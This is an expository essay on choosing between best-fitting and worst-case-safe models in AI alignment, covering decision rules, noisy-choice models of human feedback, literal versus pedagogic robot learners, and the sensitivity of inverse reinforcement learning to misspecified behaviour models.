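# Choosing between the best-fitting model and the model that fails safely in AI alignment

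## How well a model fits and what happens when it is wrong

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Its methods rely on models, which are simplified descriptions that assign probabilities to what might happen. Some models describe people, for example how someone's choices relate to their wishes, or how often a judge will see through a false argument. Others describe the environment an AI system acts in or the tactics of someone trying to misuse it. All of these models are partly wrong, so researchers repeatedly have to choose between the model that best predicts the data and one that predicts less well but does less damage when it fails.

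Rain forecasts present the same choice on a small scale. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts with the rain that fell at 42 locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. The bias may have been partly deliberate. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, reprints a passage by the forecaster Nate Silver about the channel. In it, a former vice president of the channel says that a forecast with no bias towards rain would probably get the company into trouble, because viewers forgive an unexpected dry day but resent an unexpected wet one. Bickel and Kim offer another explanation, which is that the forecasters' editing software seems to have treated all probabilities below about 30% as nearly the same.

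Suppose that carrying an umbrella is one unit of bother and getting soaked is L units. Carrying it is worthwhile when the probability of rain times L exceeds 1. At the true frequency of 5.5%, L has to exceed about 18, while at the published 20% it only has to exceed 5. Viewers whose L lies between 5 and 18 therefore carry an umbrella when they would do better to leave it at home. This unneeded bother is an example of the performance lost by making a safe assumption. Viewers with a higher L would have carried the umbrella anyway. If the forecast had given the true frequency, each viewer could have chosen a threshold to suit their own losses. They could then have been cautious in their decisions without making the model less accurate.

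### Fit, misspecification and regret

A model fits well when it accounts for the data. Researchers usually measure fit by likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed data, but they can also use predictive accuracy on new data. The best-fit model is the one that scores highest. On the "20%" days, a constant forecast of 5.5% fits better than the published forecast because its average squared error is 0.052, compared with 0.073.

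A good fit is more useful for some purposes than for others. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) revisits a comparison that the economist Trygve Haavelmo made in 1943. An astronomer cannot change the planets' courses and wants a model that fits the past and will keep fitting, whereas a planner needs to know what an intervention will do. But planners tend to use the astronomer's method. They estimate one model from the data and do whatever would be best if the estimate were exactly right, which Manski calls as-if optimisation.

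Something close to this happened in Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997. In Silver's account, which Curry reproduces, the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet, and the town's levees could hold 52. The service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees, but it published only the 49-foot figure because it feared losing the public's confidence. The river reached 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the town's homes. The forecast was respectable as a prediction but a poor basis for action on its own, because underestimating the crest by a few feet would do far more harm than overestimating it by the same amount. The ordinary margin of error was enough to justify sandbags, without any worst-case reasoning.

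Margins of error are less useful when a model is misspecified, meaning that the true process is not among those the model allows. For example, collecting more data does not fix the error of fitting a straight line to a curve. A later version of *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) cites a 1982 result by the econometrician Halbert White that the maximum-likelihood estimate for a wrong model still converges to the member of the model family closest to the truth. "Closest" here refers to the probabilities that the model assigns to the kind of data collected. It does not account for how harmful an error would be, and it gives no assurance about situations that the data rarely cover. An analyst with a very large sample and a very small margin of error can therefore still get a badly wrong answer to the question that matters.

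Regret puts the cost back in. It is the value lost compared with the best choice available had the truth been known. If w(a, s) is the payoff of action a when the true state of the world is s, then

regret(a, s) = max over all actions d of w(d, s) − w(a, s).

When a planner uses random data to choose between two actions, expected regret is the probability of choosing the worse action times the resulting loss. Manski argues that planners should judge any way of using a model by its results across all the states of the world they think possible, including those the model leaves out.

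### The model of human choice behind alignment methods

The three methods discussed below each need some model of a person. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward function specifies how much each outcome is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that a person seems to be pursuing from their observed behaviour. It therefore needs a behaviour model, which is an assumed rule linking what a person wants to what they do.

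Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main way to fit language models to their users' wishes. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output. They then train the language model to score highly without drifting too far from its starting behaviour. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard failure, overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

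Debate is a proposal for overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and attack each other's reasoning, and a less capable judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The method relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and whether that is true depends on how the judge responds to arguments.

For inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF, the usual behaviour model is the noisy-choice model. It assumes that people usually pick better options but make random mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

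P(choice) = exp(value of choice / temperature) ÷ sum of exp(value / temperature) over all options.

At a temperature near zero the person always takes the best option, and at a very high temperature the person picks at random. Many papers write the formula with a "rationality parameter" β, which is 1 divided by the temperature, and call a person who follows it Boltzmann-rational. With only two options, a and b, the formula reduces to

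P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(value of a − value of b) / temperature)).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use to fit reward models. If a is better than b by one temperature unit, the person chooses a over b 73% of the time. A gap of two units raises that to 88%.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a reasonable justification for the formula. If a person settles for an average result slightly below the best possible one, the noisy-choice model is the distribution of choices that fits this description while assuming as little else as possible (technically, the one with maximum entropy). The temperature is higher for a person who settles for less. The model is still the standard assumption in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), and the usual practice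 is to fix one temperature for all of the feedback.

The model's weakness is that it always makes the best option the most likely choice, whatever the temperature, so it cannot represent a mistake that someone makes more often than the right choice. Suppose somebody values health above dessert but orders dessert 70% of the time. An analyst who uses the model will conclude that dessert is worth more to that person, by about 0.85 temperature units. More observations only make the analyst surer, because the error is systematic, meaning it repeats in the same direction and does not average out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the general point that random noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. The formula by itself also does not fit a person who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add a separate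 assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward improves over time.

The natural remedy is a model that predicts people's behaviour better. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes one that allows for systematic mistakes, and suggests that it should infer rewards better because it predicted behaviour better. This is plausible, but a better predictor can be worse for inferring what somebody wants.

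### Four decision rules

Suppose a decision-maker has three remaining hypotheses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three actions to choose from. The table gives each action's payoff under each hypothesis, then the figures that the different rules use.

| | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) | Average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 100 | 0 | −200 | 40 | −200 | 210 |
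| Action 2 | 70 | 60 | −20 | 58 | −20 | 30 |
| Action 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

- Acting on the best-fit model means taking the likeliest hypothesis, A, as true. Action 1 pays most under A, so this rule picks action 1.
- Maximising the average means weighting each payoff by the probability of its hypothesis. Action 2 wins with 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 − 0.1 × 20 = 58.
- Maximin means choosing the action whose worst payoff is best. That is action 3, which pays 10 come what may.
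- Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The best payoffs under A, B and C are 100, 60 and 10, so action 2 has regrets of 30, 0 and 30. Action 1 could lose 210 against the best choice, and action 3 could lose 90. The rule picks action 2.

Maximin and minimax regret are both worst-case-safe because each limits the harm when assumptions fail, but here they lead to different actions. Maximin guards against ending up badly off, while minimax regret guards against doing much worse than was possible. Action 3 never hurts anybody, but minimax regret counts the 90 it forgoes under A as a loss.

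Maximin selects action 3 even when C has a probability of only 0.1. If A stays twice as likely as B, action 3 does not have the highest average until the probability of C reaches about 65%, so choosing it at 0.1 amounts to treating the least likely hypothesis as the most likely. Best fit errs in the opposite direction by treating C as impossible. Averaging avoids both errors, but it needs somewhat reliable probabilities, which may not be available under misspecification.

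Minimax regret can change its choice between two actions when another action is added, even if it rejects the new one. Adding a fourth action that yields −100 under A, −100 under B and 200 under C changes the largest regrets to 400, 220, 190 and 200, so the rule now picks action 3. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious defect in 1954. Manski replies that it is not harmful in itself, because it need not lead anyone to an action that another action beats or equals in every state. That seems right, but the rule's advice still depends on which options somebody thought to list.

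The rules come from statistics and economics. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, recommended maximin in 1950 for cases where no prior probabilities are available. He called it minimax because he counted losses instead of gains. Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, objected that the rule was "ultrapessimistic", and researchers usually credit minimax regret to the same article. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, later listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a compromise in which one keeps a set of probability distributions and chooses the action whose lowest average over that set is highest. If the probability of C in the example could be anything from 0 to 0.3, with A still twice as likely as B, the lowest averages are about −13, 41 and 10,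 so action 2 is again best.

Medicine offers a concrete example of Savage's complaint. Suppose doctors know how often the standard treatment works and know nothing about a new one. Any rule that sometimes adopts the new treatment does worse than the standard if the new treatment hardly ever works. Maximin therefore keeps the standard treatment whatever a trial shows, while minimax regret takes the result into account. Manski reports a comparison for trials with 145 patients in each arm, starting from no knowledge of either treatment. Choosing the treatment with the better average result has a largest regret of 0.01, measured in the probability of success. Requiring a conventional significance test first raises it to 0.05. By the standard of regret, the safe choice here is to follow the best estimate, although requiring the test looks more cautious. The result depends on a randomised trial,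 which removes most of the misspecification.

The same split between the two worst-case rules appears in AI training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese nearly always lay in one corner. Training for the highest average reward can produce a mouse that runs to the corner wherever the cheese is, because mazes that expose the error are too rare to affect the average much. Training worked better, though not in every case, when an adversary looked for mazes where the mouse had high regret. They then switched to maximin by having the adversary look for the lowest reward. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this adversary collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. These impossible mazes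 have the worst payoff but zero regret, since no behaviour could have done better. The mouse had nothing to learn from them and ended up incompetent even in easy mazes.

The worst case also depends on which possibilities the decision-maker includes. Removing hypothesis C from the table changes the worst payoffs to 0, 60 and 10, so maximin switches from action 3 to action 2. Adding a hypothesis D, under which action 3 has a payoff of −300 and the other two have payoffs of 0, also switches it to action 2. Neither change affects the data or the relative probabilities of A and B. An adversary who can pick the state gives a reason to plan for the worst state on the list, but someone still has to choose which states to list. Manski treats that choice as subjective, and the later version of *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that research on "robust" decisions often starts from one strong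 model and allows only modest departures from it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to optimal by minimax regret stays close to optimal under any change in the mix of mazes. The proof covers mazes that the adversary can search and assumes the reward signal is correct in the rare ones. If every training maze has its cheese in the corner, the adversary can't find one where a mouse that runs to the corner has any regret.

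## Interpreting a person who may or may not be teaching

People behave differently when they know that someone is trying to learn from them. A cook teaching a beginner to prepare chicken, for example, may wash their hands more slowly and visibly than they would alone. A robot that infers goals from behaviour has to assume either that the person is teaching or that they are not, and either assumption can be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake does less damage. They proved a general ranking of the two mistakes and then tested it on demonstrations by real people. The model that better predicted the teachers' behaviour was no better for inferring what they were teaching.

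### Literal and pedagogic behaviour

A literal human simply pursues the goal. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal and works back from the behaviour to the goal with Bayes' rule, which favours the goals that made the behaviour likely. A pedagogic human chooses behaviour that will lead a literal robot to the right goal. A pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic. (Other papers call this robot "pragmatic".)

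Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot that needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed, and it watches one person walk past. If grass is allowed, the literal human is equally likely to take either route, while the pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

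Suppose both robots start out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If they see someone on the grass, both conclude that grass is allowed. If they see someone on the pavement, the literal robot reasons that the person was certain to be there if grass is forbidden and had a probability of one half of being there if it is allowed, so it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The pedagogic robot reasons that a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed, and concludes that grass is certainly forbidden.

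Each robot goes wrong with the other's human. A literal human who happens to choose the pavement convinces the pedagogic robot of something that may be false. A pedagogic human on the pavement has made the answer plain, but the literal robot still gives a probability of 1/3 to the wrong one. To compare these errors, let a robot lose the square of the probability that it gives to the wrong answer, and average over the two possible rules about the grass:

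| Average loss | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0 | 0.250 |
| Literal robot | 0.056 | 0.167 |

For example, the literal robot watching a literal human loses (1/3)² = 0.111 if grass is forbidden. If grass is allowed, it loses nothing half the time and (2/3)² = 0.444 the other half, for an average of 0.222. The mean of 0.111 and 0.222 is 0.167.

### The ranking and its proof

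Write H0 and H1 for the literal and the pedagogic human, R0 and R1 for the literal and the pedagogic robot, and U(H, R) for the payoff that the two share. The payoff could be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the reward that the robot goes on to collect. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The proof takes one line for each inequality.

- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is a best response to H1, meaning that no robot does better with that human. This assumes that the pedagogic robot's model of teachers is exactly right and that the robot makes the best possible use of it.
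- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 is an "improving response" to R0. The human does not have to teach well. The attempt only has to leave a literal robot no worse off than if the human had not tried.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is a best response to H0. This assumes that the literal model is exactly right about people who are not teaching.

All three lines also assume that the human and the robot have the same goal, so the theorem does not cover a person who demonstrates in order to mislead.

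A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The paper words this as the pedagogic robot "always" doing worse, which is slightly too strong because the two can tie. They do in the grass example if only the robot's best guess counts. Both robots guess "forbidden" after seeing the pavement and "allowed" after seeing the grass, so each is right 100% of the time with the pedagogic human and 75% of the time with the literal one.

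A more important reservation is that comparing the two mistakes changes the human as well as the robot, and the literal robot benefits from being taught. In the table, the pedagogic robot loses 0.250 with a literal human, and the literal robot loses 0.056 with a teacher, a difference of 0.194. Of that, 0.111 comes from the literal robot having a teacher instead of a literal human, and only 0.083 comes from the pedagogic robot misreading a literal human. A designer can choose the robot but usually not the human, so the useful comparison is between the two robots in the same column.

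### Whether the literal robot is the safe choice

The ranking makes the literal robot the maximin choice, because both robots get their worst payoff with the literal human, and the literal robot does at least as well as the other robot in that case.

The theorem does not determine which robot minimax regret picks, because it gives the order of the payoffs but not the distances between them. Suppose the four payoffs, in the theorem's order, are 100, 60, 59 and 58. The literal robot's worst payoff is 59 and the pedagogic robot's is 58, so maximin picks the literal robot by one point. But the literal robot has a regret of 40 if the human is teaching, while the pedagogic robot has a regret of only 1 if the human is not, so minimax regret picks the pedagogic robot. If p is the probability that the human is teaching, the pedagogic robot has the higher average payoff when 40p exceeds 1 − p, or when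 p is above 1 in 41.

In the grass example, the literal robot's largest regret is 0.056, compared with 0.083 for the pedagogic robot. The pedagogic robot does better on average only if the chance that the person is teaching is above 60%. Whether the literal assumption is worth making therefore depends on how much a teacher's extra signals are worth and how badly the robot goes wrong if it reads signals into ordinary behaviour, neither of which the theorem determines.

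A designer can also choose a robot between the two extremes. A robot that starts with a 50% probability that the human is a teacher would, after seeing the pavement, put the probability that grass is forbidden at 0.8. Its regret is 0.020 with the pedagogic human and 0.013 with the literal one, both well below the largest regret of either of the other robots. Hedging did not help with real people, however, despite its advantage in this example.

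### The experiment with human demonstrations

Ho, Littman and colleagues collected the demonstrations for *Showing versus Doing* (2016, reposted in 2026). They recruited 60 people online and later excluded two for missing data. Each participant moved across a small grid of coloured tiles to a goal tile worth 10 points. Each colour (orange, purple or cyan) could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. After a practice phase, the experimenters told everyone which colours were safe. Participants in the literal condition then earned their points. The experimenters also told those in the teaching condition that another person would watch their route and use what they learned on a different grid, and that this person's points would add to the participant's own bonus.

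Compared with people in the literal condition, those told to teach visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth between tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the literal condition, yet won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes literal behaviour, recovered the reward function better from the teachers' routes, which is good evidence for the second line of the proof.

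Milli and Dragan gave these routes to a literal and a pedagogic robot, using behaviour models and settings from Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal model is the noisy-choice model applied to every step, where the value of a step is the most reward a person can still collect by taking it. The pedagogic model has the same form but changes the reward for each step to

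points + κ × (rise in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function),

where κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. Each robot began with equal belief in all eight reward functions, updated after every step and finally guessed the likeliest. Its score was the share of correct guesses.

The pedagogic robot watching literal people performed worst, and significantly worse than the literal robot watching teachers, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, which the theorem's first inequality rules out. This second difference was not statistically significant, so the data do not establish that the literal robot is better with teachers. They also show no sign of the expected benefit from a pedagogic robot, even in the condition designed for it.

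The pedagogic robot did beat the literal one with simulated teachers, who follow the pedagogic model exactly. The trouble with real teachers arose because the robot was a best response to teachers who fit that model, and the people in the experiment departed from it.

### Why the pedagogic robot lost its advantage

Some people in the teaching condition may not have been teaching, so Milli and Dragan checked which model described each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching condition. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

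Another model blends the two by assuming that a person follows the pedagogic model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. For the teachers as a group, α = 0.5 fitted best, and even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some steps that people took, and adding a little of the other model corrects the problem. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate on simulated teachers who all had α = 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated teacher had the α of a real participant, because α varied widely between individuals.

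These mixtures explain only part of the result. They lower the pedagogic robot's score by about ten percentage points, to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is less affected by those departures. *Showing versus Doing* contains a small example of such a departure in a simpler task with three possible goal squares. People who were teaching swerved on their way to one of the squares more often than people who were not, although an earlier version of the teaching model predicted no difference for that square. Ho and colleagues could only guess at the reason afterwards.

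Human observers seem to handle the uncertainty better than the pedagogic robot did. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed 464 routes, apparently from the same experiment, to a new group of people. They told only some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching a teacher's route multiplied the odds of judging a tile colour correctly by about 1.5, and being told that the route was communicative multiplied them by about 1.14. They found no significant interaction between the two, so there is no sign that expecting a teacher made observers less accurate when the demonstrator had only been doing the task.

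This is weaker evidence for pedagogic interpretation than it may appear. Observers got credit for each colour separately, whereas Milli and Dragan's robots had to get all three right. People who expect a teacher are also probably less rigid than a robot that has ruled out every other possibility. Still, in both studies most of the gain came from the demonstrator's effort to teach, which a literal learner also benefits from.

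### When the better predictor infers worse

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the blended model, which fitted the teachers much better, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. They explain how this can happen by separating two measures. Predictive likelihood, the usual measure of fit, is the probability that a model gives to the behaviour when the goals are known. Inferential likelihood is the probability that it gives to the true goals, using Bayes' rule, when only the behaviour is known. A robot that has to work out what somebody wants depends on inferential likelihood.

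Their example has two goals, A and B, and three behaviours, x, y and z. There are nine observations. People with goal A did x twice and y once, and people with goal B did y twice and z four times. Two models agree about goal A and disagree about goal B:

| Probability of each behaviour | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

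Model 1 has a predictive likelihood of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033. Model 2 has (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so it fits four times worse.

Inference in the example starts with the two goals equally likely. Under either model, x can only come from A and z only from B, so only the three observations of y affect the comparison. Model 1 makes y equally likely under both goals, so it gives each of the three true goals a probability of 1/2. Its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, an observed y came from B with probability 2/3 and from A with probability 1/3. One y actually came from A and two from B, so model 2's inferential likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is higher than model 1's even though model 2 predicts worse.

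The paper misprints that last product as (1/3)(2/3)³, which is about 0.099. That is less than model 1's 0.125 and would contradict the claim. The paper's own table gives the correct value, 4/27.

However, the result in this example depends on a mistaken prior. The robot starts out treating the goals as equally common, but six of the nine observations come from people with goal B. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, while model 2 overstates how often B leads to y, which happens to compensate for the prior. If the prior is corrected to 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, model 1's inferential likelihood rises to 4/27, or about 0.148, while model 2's falls to 16/125, or 0.128. When the prior matches the observed goals, no model can have a higher inferential likelihood than one that matches the behaviour exactly.

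Real behaviour models are never that accurate, and with two inaccurate models the reversal can happen without a bad prior. Suppose people hurry 90% of the time whatever they want, and take the left-hand path 70% of the time if they want A and 30% if they want B. One model predicts hurrying correctly but gives each path a 50% probability, while another predicts the path correctly but gives hurrying a 50% probability. The first model predicts better, with a geometric mean probability of 0.36 per observation, compared with 0.27 for the second. But it can never learn anything about the goal. A model's predictive likelihood increases with every regularity in behaviour it captures, including those that have nothing to do with what the person wants.

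Milli and Dragan say only that this may help explain the gridworld result. They also consider fitting models directly by inferential likelihood, but note that this is much harder to calculate because each term contains a sum over every possible goal.

### A literal robot that nobody can correct

The most direct reply came seven years later. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that the literal robot has a safety problem of its own, because its user may have no way to correct it. The grass example has the same structure as theirs. Let b be the robot's initial belief that grass is forbidden. After it sees someone keep to the pavement, the literal robot's belief becomes

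b ÷ (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b).

Walking on the pavement is the strongest signal a person can send, so one walk cannot raise the belief any higher. If b starts below 1/3, the updated belief is below 1/2, and the robot still treats grass as probably allowed.

The paper's example is a building task. Two blocks stand one on top of the other, and the person and then the robot each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape can start there just as well as on top. A literal robot that initially gives the wide shape a probability below 1/3 therefore completes the tall shape whatever the person does. A pedagogic robot assumes that anyone who wanted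 the tall shape would have made this clear by placing a block on top. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean that the person wants the wide shape, however unlikely it initially thought that shape was.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal in what they call action-separable games, where a teacher has a distinct signal for every goal and loses no reward by sending it. With one round of pedagogic reasoning, the robot then does as well as if it had known the goal from the start. They also argue that the pedagogic robot is more responsive to its user even if its model of the user is wrong.

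But a responsive robot also responds to signals that nobody meant to send. For a robot whose belief in the wide shape starts below 1/3, their scoring gives these average payoffs:

| | Wants wide, teaching | Wants wide, not teaching | Wants tall, teaching | Wants tall, not teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic robot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The 1 is there because a person who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then build the wrong thing.

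Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds in this table if the two goals are weighted by the robot's initial beliefs. If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.1 and the person is not teaching, the literal robot averages 1.8 and the pedagogic robot 1.1. The ranking reverses if the worst case is taken over goals as well. The literal robot then has a worst payoff of 0 and a largest regret of 2, while the pedagogic robot has 1 for both, so the pedagogic robot is better under both maximin and minimax regret. The two papers are consistent because the payoffs in Milli and Dragan's theorem already average over goals. The literal robot is the safe choice for a designer who doubts the model of the human but trusts the prior over goals, though it can be dangerous for one who doubts the prior.

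The reply is also limited, because its evidence comes from calculations on the block example, without human participants, and complete certainty about the goal arises only in the limit of a perfectly rational person. It therefore does not address the finding that real teachers depart from the model.

### Other learners, and changing the teacher

Experiments with artificial teachers avoid having to predict people. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) used simulated robot arms that arrange three blocks into any of 35 configurations. The pedagogical teachers earned extra reward in training whenever they could infer their own goal from their movements, and the pragmatic learners earned the same kind of reward. The score below is the share of demonstrations whose goal the learner inferred correctly, multiplied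 by the learner's success rate at reaching goals.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, literal | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary, pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The rows follow the order of Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the last row is out of place in both columns. A pragmatic learner did better than a literal one even when the teacher was not being pedagogical. This result is consistent with the theorem because "pragmatic" has a different meaning here. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that their learner has no model of the teacher's behaviour, so it is not a best response to a pedagogic human. It has learned to make its own goals easy to tell apart, and it interprets demonstrations by comparing them with what it would do itself. This skill helps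 with any teacher and requires no risky assumption about the teacher. The benefit was much larger when demonstrations were scarce.

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on helping the human teach. A simple, literal robot may be easier to teach, and the second line of their proof shows that any competent teaching will help it. This also matters for RLHF. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people often change their feedback when they believe it will train a system, and sometimes override their own judgement to instil a norm. The usual reward model still treats their comparisons as literal.

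Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could bring people's comparisons closer to the model an algorithm assumes without changing what people want. Training people to follow a model worked well on the original task. In a new task, the trained participants did not follow one of the models at all, possibly because applying it was too tiring. Rewording the question takes far less effort than training, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

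## How errors about human behaviour become errors about human goals

Training people and rewording questions only partly match human behaviour to an algorithm's assumptions, so every behaviour model will contain some error. The harm depends heavily on the kind of error. An algorithm can be badly wrong about how random people are and still infer what they want, but a slight error about how patient they are can, in the worst case, lead it to recommend something they should avoid. Even with a perfect behaviour model, many reward functions usually explain the same actions equally well, so a robot needs a rule for acting without knowing which is right.

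### Errors that a behaviour model can tolerate

Inverse reinforcement learning runs a behaviour model backwards. Write f for the assumed model, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation), and g for the way the person really turns goals into behaviour. The algorithm observes g(true reward) and looks for a reward function R such that f(R) matches it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f robust to g, with tolerance ε, if four conditions hold:

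- Whenever f(R1) = g(R2), the reward functions R1 and R2 are at most ε apart. Whatever the algorithm infers then lies within ε of the truth.
- Whenever f(R1) = f(R2), they are also at most ε apart, so the algorithm would succeed if its model were correct.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the algorithm never meets behaviour that it considers impossible.
- f and g differ somewhere, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate.

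Distance here measures how differently two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are reversed, and about 0.5 if the reward functions are unrelated. Regret, the loss from optimising the inferred reward as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The conditions fail if even one possible true reward function violates them.

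An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), used a cruder test that makes the standard models easier to compare. The test checks whether the inferred and true reward functions have the same best policies and, in a stricter version, whether they rank all policies the same way.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
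|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Noisy choice | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions are the likeliest | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The maximum-entropy model assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. It is identical to the noisy-choice model for a single choice but differs over a sequence of choices, because the bonus also makes the person favour situations that allow more random behaviour later.

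The optimality model treats every action as correct, so if the person makes even one mistake, the algorithm infers that the mistake was among the best things to do. The noisy-choice model is much more robust to mistakes. Even if people made serious mistakes as often as minor ones, contrary to the formula, the algorithm would still identify the best policy as long as the best action was the most common one in each situation. Someone who values health but orders dessert 70% of the time does not meet this condition.

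Ranking every policy correctly is harder than identifying the best one, and it matters when the best policy is no longer available and the robot has to compare the others. In that case, only an error in the temperature is harmless. An analyst who assumes twice the true temperature infers values that are all twice as large as the true ones, so the ranking doesn't change.

### Patience and other hidden parameters

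A behaviour model also needs a discount factor, the value a person puts on a reward one step later as a fraction of the same reward now. Published estimates of how people discount vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that for all three standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee for every tolerance below 0.5.

Their proof shifts reward between one step and the next. Suppose a person can walk straight home, which is worth 0 points, or take a detour. Under one candidate reward function, the detour gives 1 point immediately. Under another, it gives 91 points immediately and takes away 100 points a step later. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the detour is worth 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1 under the second function, so the person behaves identically under both. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth 91 − 0.95 × 100 = −4. If the second function is the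 true one and the analyst wrongly assumes a factor of 0.95, the analyst sees the person take the detour, explains it with the first function, and recommends the detour, even though it is worse than walking straight home by the analyst's own discount factor.

Larger rewards and penalties make the mistake worse. A detour that gives a reward of 901 and then a penalty of 1,000 is still worth 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, but it is worth −49 with a discount factor of 0.95. A smaller error in the discount factor does the same damage when the rewards and penalties are larger, and since the theorem allows them to be any size, no error is small enough to be safe. Wrong assumptions about the outcomes of the person's actions have the same effect, because reward can shift between an action's possible outcomes without changing what the person does.

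How worrying this is depends on which reward functions are plausible. The example needs large rewards and penalties that nearly cancel, which most tasks lack. Skalse and Abate note that a smaller set of candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, provided it still includes the true one. For instance, if only one step can carry any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But pleasures that have unpleasant effects later, such as drinking that leads to a hangover, are fairly common, and they are among the cases where people would most want an assistant to understand them.

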